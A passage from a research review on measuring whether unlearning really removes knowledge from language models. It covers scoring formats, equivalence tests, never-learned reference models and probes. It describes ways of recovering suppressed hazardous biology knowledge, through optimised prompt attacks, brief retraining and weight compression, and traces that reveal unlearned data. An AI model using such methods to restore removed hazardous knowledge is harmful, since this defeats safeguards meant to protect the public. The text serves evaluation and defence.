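ELM (erasing via language modelling) trains the model towards the answers it gives when prompted to write as a novice in the subject. Two other judges, a larger entailment model and GPT-4o-mini, ranked the methods in the same order.

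The ranking doesn't show that NPO removed the most knowledge, because a model that writes nonsense can't state any fact and will score near zero on entailment whether or not it has kept the knowledge. On one question that Fan and colleagues print, both unlearned models switched from the correct answer, B, to D. When asked for a written answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string, and the RMU model replied "it is not the way it is added by someone".

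The logits support this reading. NPO pushed the logits of all four option letters down to similarly low values, while the tokens of its malformed output had much higher logits. RMU left the logits closer to those of the original model but changed the ranking of the letters. NPO also did more general damage, as the model scored 46% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, after NPO and 60% after RMU.

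RMU changes how the model ranks the answer letters, but this change is also ambiguous. It could come from lost knowledge or from a new preference for one letter, regardless of the answer it labels. Rotating the options among the letters would reveal such a preference.

In another of their experiments, they used NPO to make a model forget the text of certain books, and its written answers to questions about them scored 2 out of 100. When they compressed the weights to four bits, the score rose to 30. Compression adds no information about the books, so the model must have kept some that its earlier answers did not show. The effect was specific to that case. Compression lowered the RMU model's score from 24 to 8, while also damaging its answers about the books it was meant to remember, and it left the NPO model's multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP at 28%.

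A free-recall score also depends on the cues in the question, and the same change in wording can raise or lower the score depending on the unlearning method. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) rewrote questions about Harry Potter and US senators to name more of the people, places or bills connected with the subject. This raised the rate of factually correct answers from 11% to 69% in models trained on questions about the forgotten topic paired with generic replies, but lowered it from 13% to 4% in models trained using gradient ascent with a retain loss. The extra names may have given away part of the answers, which could explain the rise but not the fall.

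### One model, several verdicts

Whether unlearning seems to have worked can depend on the scoring method, even when the questions stay the same. Feng and colleagues compared scoring WMDP questions by the most probable letter, by the average log-probability of each answer's text, and by the model's written reply.

They first tested a prompt attack, which uses a computer search to find text that draws out correct answers when placed before each question. With the same model and the same added text, accuracy was 53.9% when the model answered by letter and 26.3% when it wrote a reply. The first figure suggests that much of the knowledge survived. The second is close to chance if the model saw four options when writing its reply. If it saw no options, guessing would score close to zero, so 26.3% would also be evidence of knowledge.

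Retraining results also depended on the scoring method. After a little further training, unlearned models regained nearly all of their original accuracy when Feng and colleagues scored the answer letters, but much less when they scored the answer texts, particularly for models unlearned with NPO.

In another experiment, they searched for the shortest prompt that made a model give the right answer, and counted a success if that prompt was shorter than a set length. They used three definitions of a right answer. The table compares the unlearned models' success rates on biology questions with the original model's.

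| What the model had to do | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Make the right letter more probable than the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Make the right letter more probable than every other token | Much lower | Much lower |
| Write the text of the right answer | Lower | Higher |

The difference between the first two rows probably reflects a change in how readily the model answers with a letter at all. For example, the model that was pushed towards declining in the first section's table would pass the first test and fail the second.

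The conclusion about NPO depends on how the evaluator summarises the searches as well as on the answer format. NPO's higher success rate in the last row would suggest that unlearning made the answers easier to obtain. The same kind of search can give a compression ratio, which is the length of the answer divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. The median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU, so by this measure both methods made the answers harder to obtain.

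Feng and colleagues recommend testing a model in the formats people will use and reporting the results for all formats side by side. If the model shows the knowledge in any format, and the test didn't supply it, unlearning has not removed it, even if the model does poorly in another format.

### Tests that may teach the answer

A test must not supply the knowledge it is checking for, which is hard to ensure when the test retrains the model or optimises its prompt. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which an unlearned model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on a handful of examples from the retain set. Those examples could hardly have contained the answers to more than a thousand questions. This suggests that the model had kept the knowledge and that the training only made it accessible again.

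But training on one set of questions can raise a model's score on another set even when the model has never seen the material. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on some of them. Its accuracy then rose significantly on questions about other authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these other authors, and the facts about one author don't determine the facts about another. The questions must therefore share patterns that help a model pick the right option, perhaps in how the correct answers are worded.

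Models generally recovered with fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data, such as multiple-choice questions for both. An evaluator who doesn't know which format the developers used could therefore miss knowledge that a better-informed evaluator would recover.

An optimised prompt could also, in principle, contain the answers that it seems to draw out of the model. Feng and colleagues estimate that an added text of the usual length can hold about 1,500 bits. Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so specifying the answers to 55% of 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits.

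To test whether an optimised prompt can inject knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small model on the full set of test questions until it overfitted, then optimised a text on that copy. Placing the text before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prompt injected knowledge, but the text may have helped the original model use what it already knew, or made it better at choosing answer letters. The experiment shows only what is possible, because the search normally uses fewer than ten questions and so has no direct access to the answers to the rest.

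Running the same procedure on a model that never learned the forget set would help separate these explanations, because any gain in that model can't come from surviving knowledge of the set. Feng and colleagues also propose that evaluators state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add. They treat tests for memorised text as one-sided evidence. If a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long passage, the information is very likely present, but a failure to reproduce it doesn't show that the information is gone.

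### Losing the sentence but keeping the name

Unlearning can block recall by suppressing the words that lead up to an answer. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, using TOFU questions that ask for an invented author's name. The answers follow a template. One begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City", gives the date of birth and ends with the name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The question already contains the place and date, so only the name is new.

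They calculated the average loss, or negative log-probability, separately for the template tokens and the name tokens:

loss ratio = L_template / L_name

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means the training suppressed the common phrasing more than the name. The questions and answers in the forget set repeat the same sentence forms, so making those forms improbable is an easy way to lower the forget loss.

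To check whether the model had retained the names, Yoon and colleagues supplied the whole template and let the model continue. It produced the correct name about 90% of the time. The test was small, with only ten authors in the forget set, but the result is hard to explain by guessing. The template contained no facts that weren't already in the question, and a model that had never been trained on these invented people would almost never produce their full names.

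The pattern also shows how a comparison of answer texts can find what free recall misses. Let a right and a wrong answer share a template and differ only in the name. The log-probability of each is the template's part plus the name's part, so the difference between them is

log P(right) − log P(wrong) = log P(right name | template) − log P(wrong name | template)

Because the template cancels, this difference would stay the same even if unlearning made the template so improbable that the model never started the sentence. Dividing by length preserves the cancellation only if both answers have the same number of tokens.

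Paraphrasing the forget-set questions before unlearning largely removed the effect. The loss ratio then stayed near 1, and the success rate with the supplied template fell to 30% after 25 steps and later to zero. These results are better evidence of forgetting than the model's silence when asked the original question, although other cues might still elicit the names.

### Questions that the options give away

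Multiple-choice tests can also give a model credit for knowledge it doesn't have. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering hazardous biology out of the training data produces models that don't know it. It found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, and that three language models shown the options without the question scored between 50% and 55%.

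All three models picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed independently, they would have all been right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust multiple-choice test. The table shows the accuracy of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on both groups of questions.

| Model | All questions | Questions with shortcuts | Robust questions |
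|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

They also made a cloze test, leaving out 197 questions that make no sense unless the model sees the options, such as those with "both A and C" as an option. On the remaining 1,076, the filtered models scored at about chance. The evaluator still supplies the four answers and compares the probabilities the model gives them, so the cloze test doesn't measure free recall. But the model can't compare the options with one another, which removes some of the shortcuts.

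The difference between the two formats could mean that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and got their extra points on the robust test from remaining shortcuts or general biology knowledge. It could also mean that the cloze test is too hard to detect weak knowledge. Unfamiliarity with multiple choice probably doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores, because when O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice questions, both gained only about two points on the robust test.

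These filtered models are the closest available approximation to a model that never learned the WMDP material, and they score about 40% on the full question set, where guessing would give 25%. Fan and colleagues measured much lower scores, 27–28%, after RMU and NPO. The comparison is rough because the base models differ and the filters may have missed some documents. Still, a model that had only forgotten the material could use the shortcuts, so the lower scores suggest that RMU and NPO also disrupted how the model answers questions in this subject.

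The format also changed which method looked best. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its activations on hazardous text no longer resemble the original ones. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more, and filtering lowered cloze scores slightly more.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering and circuit breaking with an open-book test. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models answered well, as expected of models that lack the facts but can read. Models with circuit breaking often failed even though the prompt contained the answer. Missing knowledge can't explain that failure, so circuit breaking must impair the use of information on the topic, even when it is in the prompt.

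### Reading the two results together

The table below shows the conclusions each pair of results can support. "High" means clearly better than a model that never learned the material scores on the same questions, and "low" means about the same as that model. All rows assume that the test did not teach the model the answers.

| Forced choice | Free recall | What the pair supports | Useful next test |
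|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model has the knowledge and can express it. | Not needed |
| High | Low, with readable wrong answers | The model recognises answers that it doesn't recall. This may reflect only the greater difficulty of recall. | Ask the original model the same open questions; supply the opening of the answer |
| High | Low, with refusals or unreadable text | Knowledge survives, and something else prevents a written answer. | Compare the probabilities of right and wrong answer texts |
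| Low | High | Knowledge survives, but the multiple-choice format hides it. | Rotate the options or remove the letters |
| Low | Low, with readable wrong answers | The knowledge may be gone, or neither format may reach it. | Add cues; give open-book questions |
| Low | Low, with unreadable text | The model is damaged, and neither result shows whether the knowledge survives. | Test unrelated abilities; compare answer texts |
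| Below the never-learned model | Low | Something besides forgetting has changed, such as a preference for one letter, avoidance of right answers or a general failure to answer. | Rotate the options; give open-book questions |

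## Showing that knowledge is gone

A model that scores at chance in both forced choice and free recall may have lost the knowledge, but the scores alone don't establish this. The test may be too small to detect what remains, and a model that never learned the material may not score at chance. A better test would show that any remaining knowledge is below a stated amount, and would compare the model with one that never learned the material.

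### What a chance-level score leaves open

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 four-option questions. For a model that guesses blindly on all of them, the standard error of the score is

√(0.25 × 0.75/1,273) = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points, so about 95% of such scores fall between 22.6% and 27.4%. Smaller tests are less precise. The chemistry part has only 408 questions, according to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which gives a standard error of 2.1 points.

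A score of 27% on the biology questions is therefore consistent with blind guessing. It is also consistent with a model that knows 2.7% of the answers (about 34) and guesses the rest, or one that has very weak evidence on every question, with a uniform d′ of about 0.08. Sampling error allows for more knowledge. The 95% confidence interval runs from 24.6% to 29.4%, and its upper end corresponds to knowing 5.9% of the answers (75 questions) or to a uniform d′ of about 0.17.

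If a model's true accuracy is 27%, a test of this size has only about a 38% chance of showing a significant difference from 25%. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 3,700 questions.

The average score doesn't distinguish a model that knows 34 answers from one with a d′ of 0.08 on every question. The 34 answers could matter a great deal if they concern something dangerous, while a d′ of 0.08 is almost useless on any single question. Asking each question four times, with the options rotated, can separate the two cases. A model that guessed independently each time would get all four rotations right on about 5 of the 1,273 questions, and one that also knew 34 answers would do so on about 39. Real models often prefer the same answer every time without knowing whether it is right, so the evaluator should compare this count with that of a model that never learned the material. *Increasing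 power for detecting awareness* makes a similar point about people. Tests of whether every participant is unaware of a stimulus detect a small aware minority better than tests of the group's average do.

Psychologists have often mistaken a null result from an insensitive test for evidence of absence. In one kind of experiment, people search for a letter T among Ls and become faster at layouts that repeat. They then try to recognise the repeated layouts, and researchers have taken chance-level recognition as a sign that the learning was unconscious. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 181 analyses of these recognition tests and related guessing tests. They found that 21.5% were significant, when at most 5% should have been if nobody was aware of the repetition.

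When Vadillo and colleagues pooled only the non-significant results, people still beat chance by an average of 0.16 standard deviations. *Regressive research* puts the average power of these tests at about 0.2, so a typical test would have missed a real effect about four times out of five.

### Deciding in advance how little counts as none

In an ordinary significance test, the null hypothesis is that the model is guessing, and researchers reject it only if the data are inconsistent with it. A small test may have too little data to do this, which makes unlearning look successful. An equivalence test instead uses the null hypothesis that the model retains at least a stated amount of knowledge, so researchers need enough evidence to reject that before they can conclude that the model retains less.

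*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST). The tester chooses a lower and an upper bound around the reference value before collecting data. One test must reject values at or below the lower bound, and the other values at or above the upper bound. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between the bounds. The method comes from drug research, where companies use it to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

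Suppose the tester counts knowing less than 5% of the answers as knowing none. A model that knew 5% and guessed the rest would average 28.75%, so that is the upper bound. On 1,273 questions, a model has to score 26.6% or less to pass. A score of 27% fails, but it also doesn't differ significantly from the 25% expected from guessing. Lakens calls this outcome undetermined, meaning that the data support neither the presence of knowledge nor its absence.

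With a limit of 10%, the upper bound would be 32.5% and the same score would pass easily. Testers therefore have to set the limit before they see the result. If they only want to know whether knowledge remains, they need only the upper bound. The lower bound is for detecting scores so far below chance that guessing is unlikely to explain them.

Stricter limits require larger tests. To give a model that really is guessing an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about 870 questions if the limit is 5% of the answers, 5,300 if it is 2%, and 21,000 if it is 1%.

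Choosing the limit is harder than doing the arithmetic. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. Under that rule, a test for hazardous knowledge would allow more knowledge to remain if it had fewer questions. Basing the limit on how much knowledge could do harm would avoid this.

Other researchers base the limit on the variation between training runs. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) sets it at 5 percentage points for image classifiers because results varied by 3 to 4 points between runs. The paper adds that unlearning researchers usually judge similarity by inspection and appear not to have tested it with TOST.

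Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, did use it on language models. They taught small models a few invented facts and then applied several unlearning methods, producing 820 unlearned models. A one-sided test for remaining knowledge passed 322 of these. But for only 28% of the 322 could they show that the forgotten facts had become equivalent to facts the model had never seen, within a margin of 0.93 nats (units of natural log-probability), which allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of 2.5.

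Their results also show a weakness in margins based on noise. They later set each model family's margin to match its variation between retraining runs. Of the 38 models that met all their criteria, 29 came from the Qwen family, which had the widest margin because it varied most. Only 4 of the 38 still passed under the narrowest family margin.

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) proposes an easier standard, under which the unlearned model only has to be closer to a retrained model than to the original. The test presumes that the model meets this standard unless the data show otherwise, so too little data again favours the unlearning method. A model can also meet the standard and still retain much of the knowledge it was meant to lose.

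### Using the same questions for both models

An evaluator who compares an unlearned model with a never-learned one should give both the same questions and analyse the differences question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between two scores:

SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. If both models score about 40% on the WMDP biology questions, each score has a standard error of 1.4 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the difference. If r is 0.5, pairing reduces that error to 1.4 points, which is as precise as an unpaired comparison on twice as many questions. Pairing helps only if the models tend to answer the same questions correctly, so there is no gain if both guess independently and r is about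 0.

Evaluators can reduce the noise further by averaging several answers to each question, or by scoring the probability the model assigns to the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging over five successive training checkpoints increased the paired difference between two models, measured in standard errors, from 1.7 to 3.5.

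Related questions have the opposite effect, making a score look more precise than it is when they are counted as independent. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and a model that has kept some information about an author may get many of them right. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one. Paraphrases of a question are also related, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

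### Why chance is often the wrong standard

These methods need a reference score, and chance is often the wrong one. For example, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored about 40% on the full set of WMDP biology questions.

The forget set may also lack the knowledge being tested. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget set texts for long keywords from each correct WMDP answer. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of those matches were coincidences. A model that had perfectly forgotten the cybersecurity texts could still answer questions whose answers it had learned elsewhere. Lowering its score to 25% would require removing knowledge that the forget set doesn't contain.

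### Models with known contents

Besides scoring behaviour, researchers look inside unlearned models for signs of the missing facts, usually without checking that their methods can tell hidden knowledge from absent knowledge. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran that check on models built to contain or lack certain facts, which the paper calls anchors.

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city, chosen from 12. The forget set contains 48 of these people, the retain set contains 60, and the other 48 are controls whom none of the models learned about. Kaleem then built three kinds of anchor from each of two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

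The present anchor learned about everyone in the forget and retain sets, and it answers every forget-set question correctly. The absent anchor is a never-learned model, trained the same way but without the forget set. Kaleem made the suppressed anchors by applying NPO, which lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, to only the upper layers of the present anchor. In one of them, only the last of GPT-2's 12 blocks of layers could change. The lower layers are unchanged, so they still hold whatever they encoded about the birth cities.

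Kaleem also applied unlearning methods to whole models. To compare models at a similar stage, Kaleem used the earliest checkpoint at which forget-set accuracy had fallen to 15% or less without too much harm to performance on the retain set or prediction of ordinary text. RMU met these conditions only on Qwen3. Most of the NPO runs on Qwen3 met them only after Kaleem relaxed the limit on general damage. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, never met them.

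Each diagnostic scores every person in the forget set, and an AUC compares the tested model's scores with those of the never-learned model. The AUC is above 0.5 if the tested model's scores tend to be higher and below 0.5 if they tend to be lower, so values near 0 separate the models as well as values near 1.

Accuracy did not separate the suppressed anchors from the never-learned model, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.55 for questions in the original wording and 0.51 to 0.58 for paraphrases. An evaluator who looked only at answers would have concluded that the suppressed anchors had forgotten the facts. The table shows the other diagnostics.

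| Diagnostic | Suppressed anchors | After NPO | After RMU (Qwen3 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the city | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.55 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the right city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

The probe, trained on data from other people, predicts a person's city from the model's activations. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, to show which words already score highest there. For the relearning test, Kaleem trained each model on half of the forget-set people and measured how much its accuracy rose on the other half.

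Two more never-learned models, trained with different random seeds, show how much these values vary by chance. Most of their values were between 0.44 and 0.56, but the log-probability values on Qwen3 varied more, from 0.37 to 0.63. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one never-learned model, so chance variation in that test was not measured.

All four diagnostics in the table detect the knowledge in the suppressed anchors, but they give conflicting results for NPO and RMU. In those two, the probe finds no more about the cities than it does in the never-learned model, yet relearning is faster than in that model. The extra training on half of the people could not have supplied the answers for the other half, because one person's city can't be inferred from another's. A probe result at the never-learned level is therefore not enough to show that knowledge is gone.

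The evidence from relearning is much stronger for RMU than for NPO. With 48 people, an AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so the values of 0.58 to 0.61 for NPO on Qwen3 could each be due to chance, though all three runs are above 0.5. RMU's 0.82 is well outside the range expected by chance.

Anchors can also expose a bad diagnostic, such as using how far activations move to judge whether they have lost information. An earlier version of the study treated a change as specific to the forget set if activations moved at least 1.5 times as far for forget-set people as for controls. Kaleem tried this rule on LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could read about the city. On GPT-2 the ratio was only 1.08 to 1.40, so the rule missed a real removal. On Qwen3 the rule accepted a suppressed anchor with a ratio of 1.60.

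The present anchor also helps check the scoring software. In an early version, a bug gave GPT-2 the wrong positions for words in padded prompts. The present anchor then scored 38% on the forget set, although it had learned every answer. In an ordinary unlearning test, that error would have looked like lost knowledge.

### Less probable than if the model had never known

The log-probability of the right city was the only diagnostic that flagged every unlearned model, and measuring it requires no access to weights or activations. In GPT-2, the never-learned model, which was never trained on the person, gave the right city an average log-probability of −9.0. An even guess among the 12 cities would give −2.5, so this model was usually confident in a wrong answer. After NPO, the average was −33 in one run and −36 in another, making the right city more than ten billion times less probable than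 in the never-learned model.

Unlearning could cause this drop by damaging the model generally, without targeting the forgotten facts. The control people make it possible to separate the two effects. None of the models learned where they were born, so any fall in the probability of their cities reflects something other than forgetting them. If ΔF is the change for forget-set people relative to the never-learned model, and ΔC is the same change for controls, then

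targeted suppression = ΔF − ΔC

The table gives these changes in nats for some of the models.

| Model | Controls (ΔC) | Forget set (ΔF) | Targeted suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed anchor (last block trained) | −14.1 | −36.8 | −22.7 |
| GPT-2 after NPO, first run | −15.9 | −23.7 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3, suppressed anchor (last block trained) | −20.6 | −59.4 | −38.8 |
| Qwen3 after NPO, second run | −14.6 | −46.1 | −31.5 |
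| Qwen3 after RMU | −1.2 | −7.8 | −6.7 |

About two thirds of the drop in the first NPO run on GPT-2 also occurred for the controls. After RMU, nearly all of the drop was specific to the forget set. The 95% interval for targeted suppression excluded zero in every unlearned model. Subtracting the drop on the controls may understate targeted suppression, because questions about the controls use the same sentence patterns and suppression could have spread to them from the forget set.

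The low probability shows that unlearning left a trace, but not that the model can still use the fact. NPO lowers the probability of the particular answer in its training data, and can push it below the level in a model that never saw that answer. The model may then avoid a city without being able to name it, choose it or reason from it. The AUC was about the same for the suppressed anchors, which certainly contain the knowledge, as for the models in which the probe found nothing, so this diagnostic can't distinguish the two.

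The trace left by unlearning may not identify the city where a forgotten person was born. If unlearning made every city less probable after the person's name, the right city's log-probability would fall with the rest. That would reveal that someone had targeted the person, but not where the person was born. An evaluator can check this by also measuring the log-probabilities of wrong cities. If the right city's fell much further than the others, an outsider who can see the probabilities might work out the birthplace by looking for an unusually improbable city.

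Other research distinguishes traces from usable knowledge. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, note that an attacker may be able to infer what a model has unlearned even if no question retrieves it. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found detectable traces of unlearning in both outputs and activations. A sign that a company deleted someone's data at their request could itself be a privacy problem for that person.

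Yang and Yeung found unlearned models that had kept some knowledge, which appeared only in paraphrases that the training had not used. On the wording used in training, the models had looked adequate when compared with the never-learned model. Kaleem cites Yang and Yeung as having found the same gap, at 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, but their figure is a negative log-probability, so a lower value means that the answer was more probable than in the never-learned model. Yang and Yeung also found, in agreement with Kaleem, that gradient ascent and NPO often made forgotten facts far less probable than in the never-learned model.

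A model can also match the never-learned model's probabilities while still knowing the facts. Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from the logits of the answer tokens in models that knew the facts. In 12 of 45 cases, this happened to bring the probabilities close enough to the never-learned level to pass every test based on outputs. A relearning test would have exposed the knowledge, because a model altered this way relearns the facts at once.

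Two models can also agree on the tested inputs and differ on similar ones. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, compared unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones. For more than 7% of the forgotten images, the unlearned model still recognised very slightly altered versions that the retrained model did not.

### When nobody can train a never-learned model

Retraining is expensive even for models far smaller than the leading ones. O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs, to train each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their pretraining runs cost $476,000 in total.

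Yoon, Jun and No recommend using the best available substitute and stating what it fails to reproduce. If the model learned the material in a late stage of training, developers can repeat only that stage without it. This takes much less compute, but it works only if the earlier training data didn't contain the same facts. Developers can also retrain a smaller model, but it may be worse at working out answers it never learned, which would set the score expected from a model without the knowledge too low.

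Another substitute is a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set. If the developers kept one, it requires no extra training. But it also lacks everything else the model learned afterwards, so a lower score may reflect weaker general ability as well as the missing facts.

Even a properly retrained model is only one of many that the same data could have produced. When Yang and Yeung retrained their models, the log-probability of a fact often changed by several tenths of a nat, and in some families by much more. The gap between an unlearned model and a single model that never learned the fact may be no larger than the gap between two models that never learned it.

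Yang and Yeung also tested a substitute that needs no retraining, in which the evaluator invents new facts of the same kind as the forgotten ones. The evaluator then measures how much each fact's probability differs between the unlearned model and the base model, which had learned neither set. If the forgotten facts have gained more probability than the new ones, the unlearned model has kept some knowledge of them.

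Because the comparison uses ranks, the number of new facts limits how small the p-value can be. With four forgotten facts and four new ones, there are only 70 ways to divide the ranks between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. With 20 candidate models, the correction for multiple tests required a p-value of 0.0025 or less. The test therefore could not reject any model, however much the model remembered, and it rejected none of the 820. With 16 new facts, the smallest possible p-value fell to 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 models. New facts are easy to add because they play no part in training.

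This substitute fails if the retain set helps a model guess the forgotten answers. On TOFU, a model that never learned the forget set can still pick up the answer style from the remaining authors. Its average loss on the forget set was about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 for unrelated new questions. The loss on unrelated questions therefore set a standard that no unlearned model could meet, and the test rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs.

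Testers can find such problems by trying their criteria on models already known to have or lack the knowledge, if such models are available. Yang and Yeung's original criteria rejected the never-learned model in 44 of 45 cases, partly because the criteria required a better memory of the retain set than most of the original models had before unlearning.

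## Information that does not reach the answer

A model can also score low without having lost knowledge or shifted its criterion. The network may hold the relevant information while its readout, the step that turns information into an answer, does not use it or uses it in reverse.

Suppose a model's activations contain two numbers for each statement. The first tracks truth. It averages +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1, so it separates them with a d′ of 2. The second tracks how formal the wording is, has the same standard deviation and is unrelated to truth. The model's evidence for "true" is a weighted sum of the two. The rows of the table below differ only in the weights, not in the activations.

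| Weight on truth | Weight on formality | d′ of the answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0 | −2.0 | 0.08 |

A model that puts no weight on truth when it answers will respond just like one that has lost the knowledge. A reversed weight is easier to recognise. If a large test gives an AUC clearly below 0.5, the evidence behind the answers must tend to rank false items above true ones. A criterion shift can't explain this, because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off.

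A negative d′ from a single pair of rates is less conclusive. If the evidence averages 0.5 for true statements and 0 for false ones, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, a cut-off at −1 gives a hit rate of 0.77 and a false-alarm rate of 0.84. The d′ is then −0.25, even though the AUC is 0.59, which is above chance.

### Ranking answers from outputs and from activations

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether language models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs express. For each question they collect right and wrong answers, score every answer, and compare all the pairs that contain one of each:

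K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K is therefore the accuracy on a two-option forced choice between a random right answer and a random wrong one. It equals the AUC within that question, by the area theorem, except that K counts ties as errors.

K can be calculated from any score computed from the model. Three of the four scores use only outputs: the probability of the answer's text, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. The fourth comes from a linear probe that reads the activations after the question and answer. The table shows three of these scores from Gemma-2-9B for the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus with the same number as a BMW engine.

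| Answer | Probability of the text | Judged correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but its highest score is 0.465, so a cutoff of 0.5 would reject all six answers.

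The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe's K was higher than the best output score's K for every model and type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and only 14% for Llama-3-8B, which implies about 49% for Mistral-7B if the average weights the three models equally.

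These gaps depend on how well the output scores capture the model's knowledge. Asking the model to judge an answer worked better than either text probability in every case, and it is the reason Llama's gap is so small. A better prompt might shrink the other gaps too.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the right answer was added to the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%. Much of the possible gain was therefore lost because the model never generated the right answer.

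### Judging who wrote a text

Those questions test a model's memory. *Represented but misread*, a November 2026 study by Jochen Laubrock, starts with the task of judging whether a human or an AI wrote a German text, for which the prompt contains all the information. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to turn them into assistants.

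The evidence variable was the log-probability of answering "AI" minus that of answering "human". Laubrock calculated d′ from its AUC, so a misplaced cut-off can't make d′ negative. Probes separated AI text from human text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspapers and 3.70 for the textbooks, but the answers separated them much less well. The table gives the answers' d′ before and after post-training, averaged over the three sets of texts for the authorship task. It also includes a second task, judging whether negated statements are true.

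| Model | Authorship | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 → −0.52 | 0.06 → 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.42 → −0.02 | 1.97 → 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.16 → −0.61 | 4.54 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.11 → −0.20 | 0.80 → 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.09 → −0.27 | −0.88 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.19 → 0.13 | 4.54 → 3.80 |

Post-training lowered d′ for authorship by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments. Given one human text and one AI text, this model would favour the answer "AI" more strongly for the human text 76% of the time.

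The written answers would have hidden this. In 23 of 36 combinations of model, version and text set, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, which looks like just an extreme criterion. The decline also varied a lot. Laubrock tried three prompt wordings, and d′ fell under all three in only 8 of the 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version.

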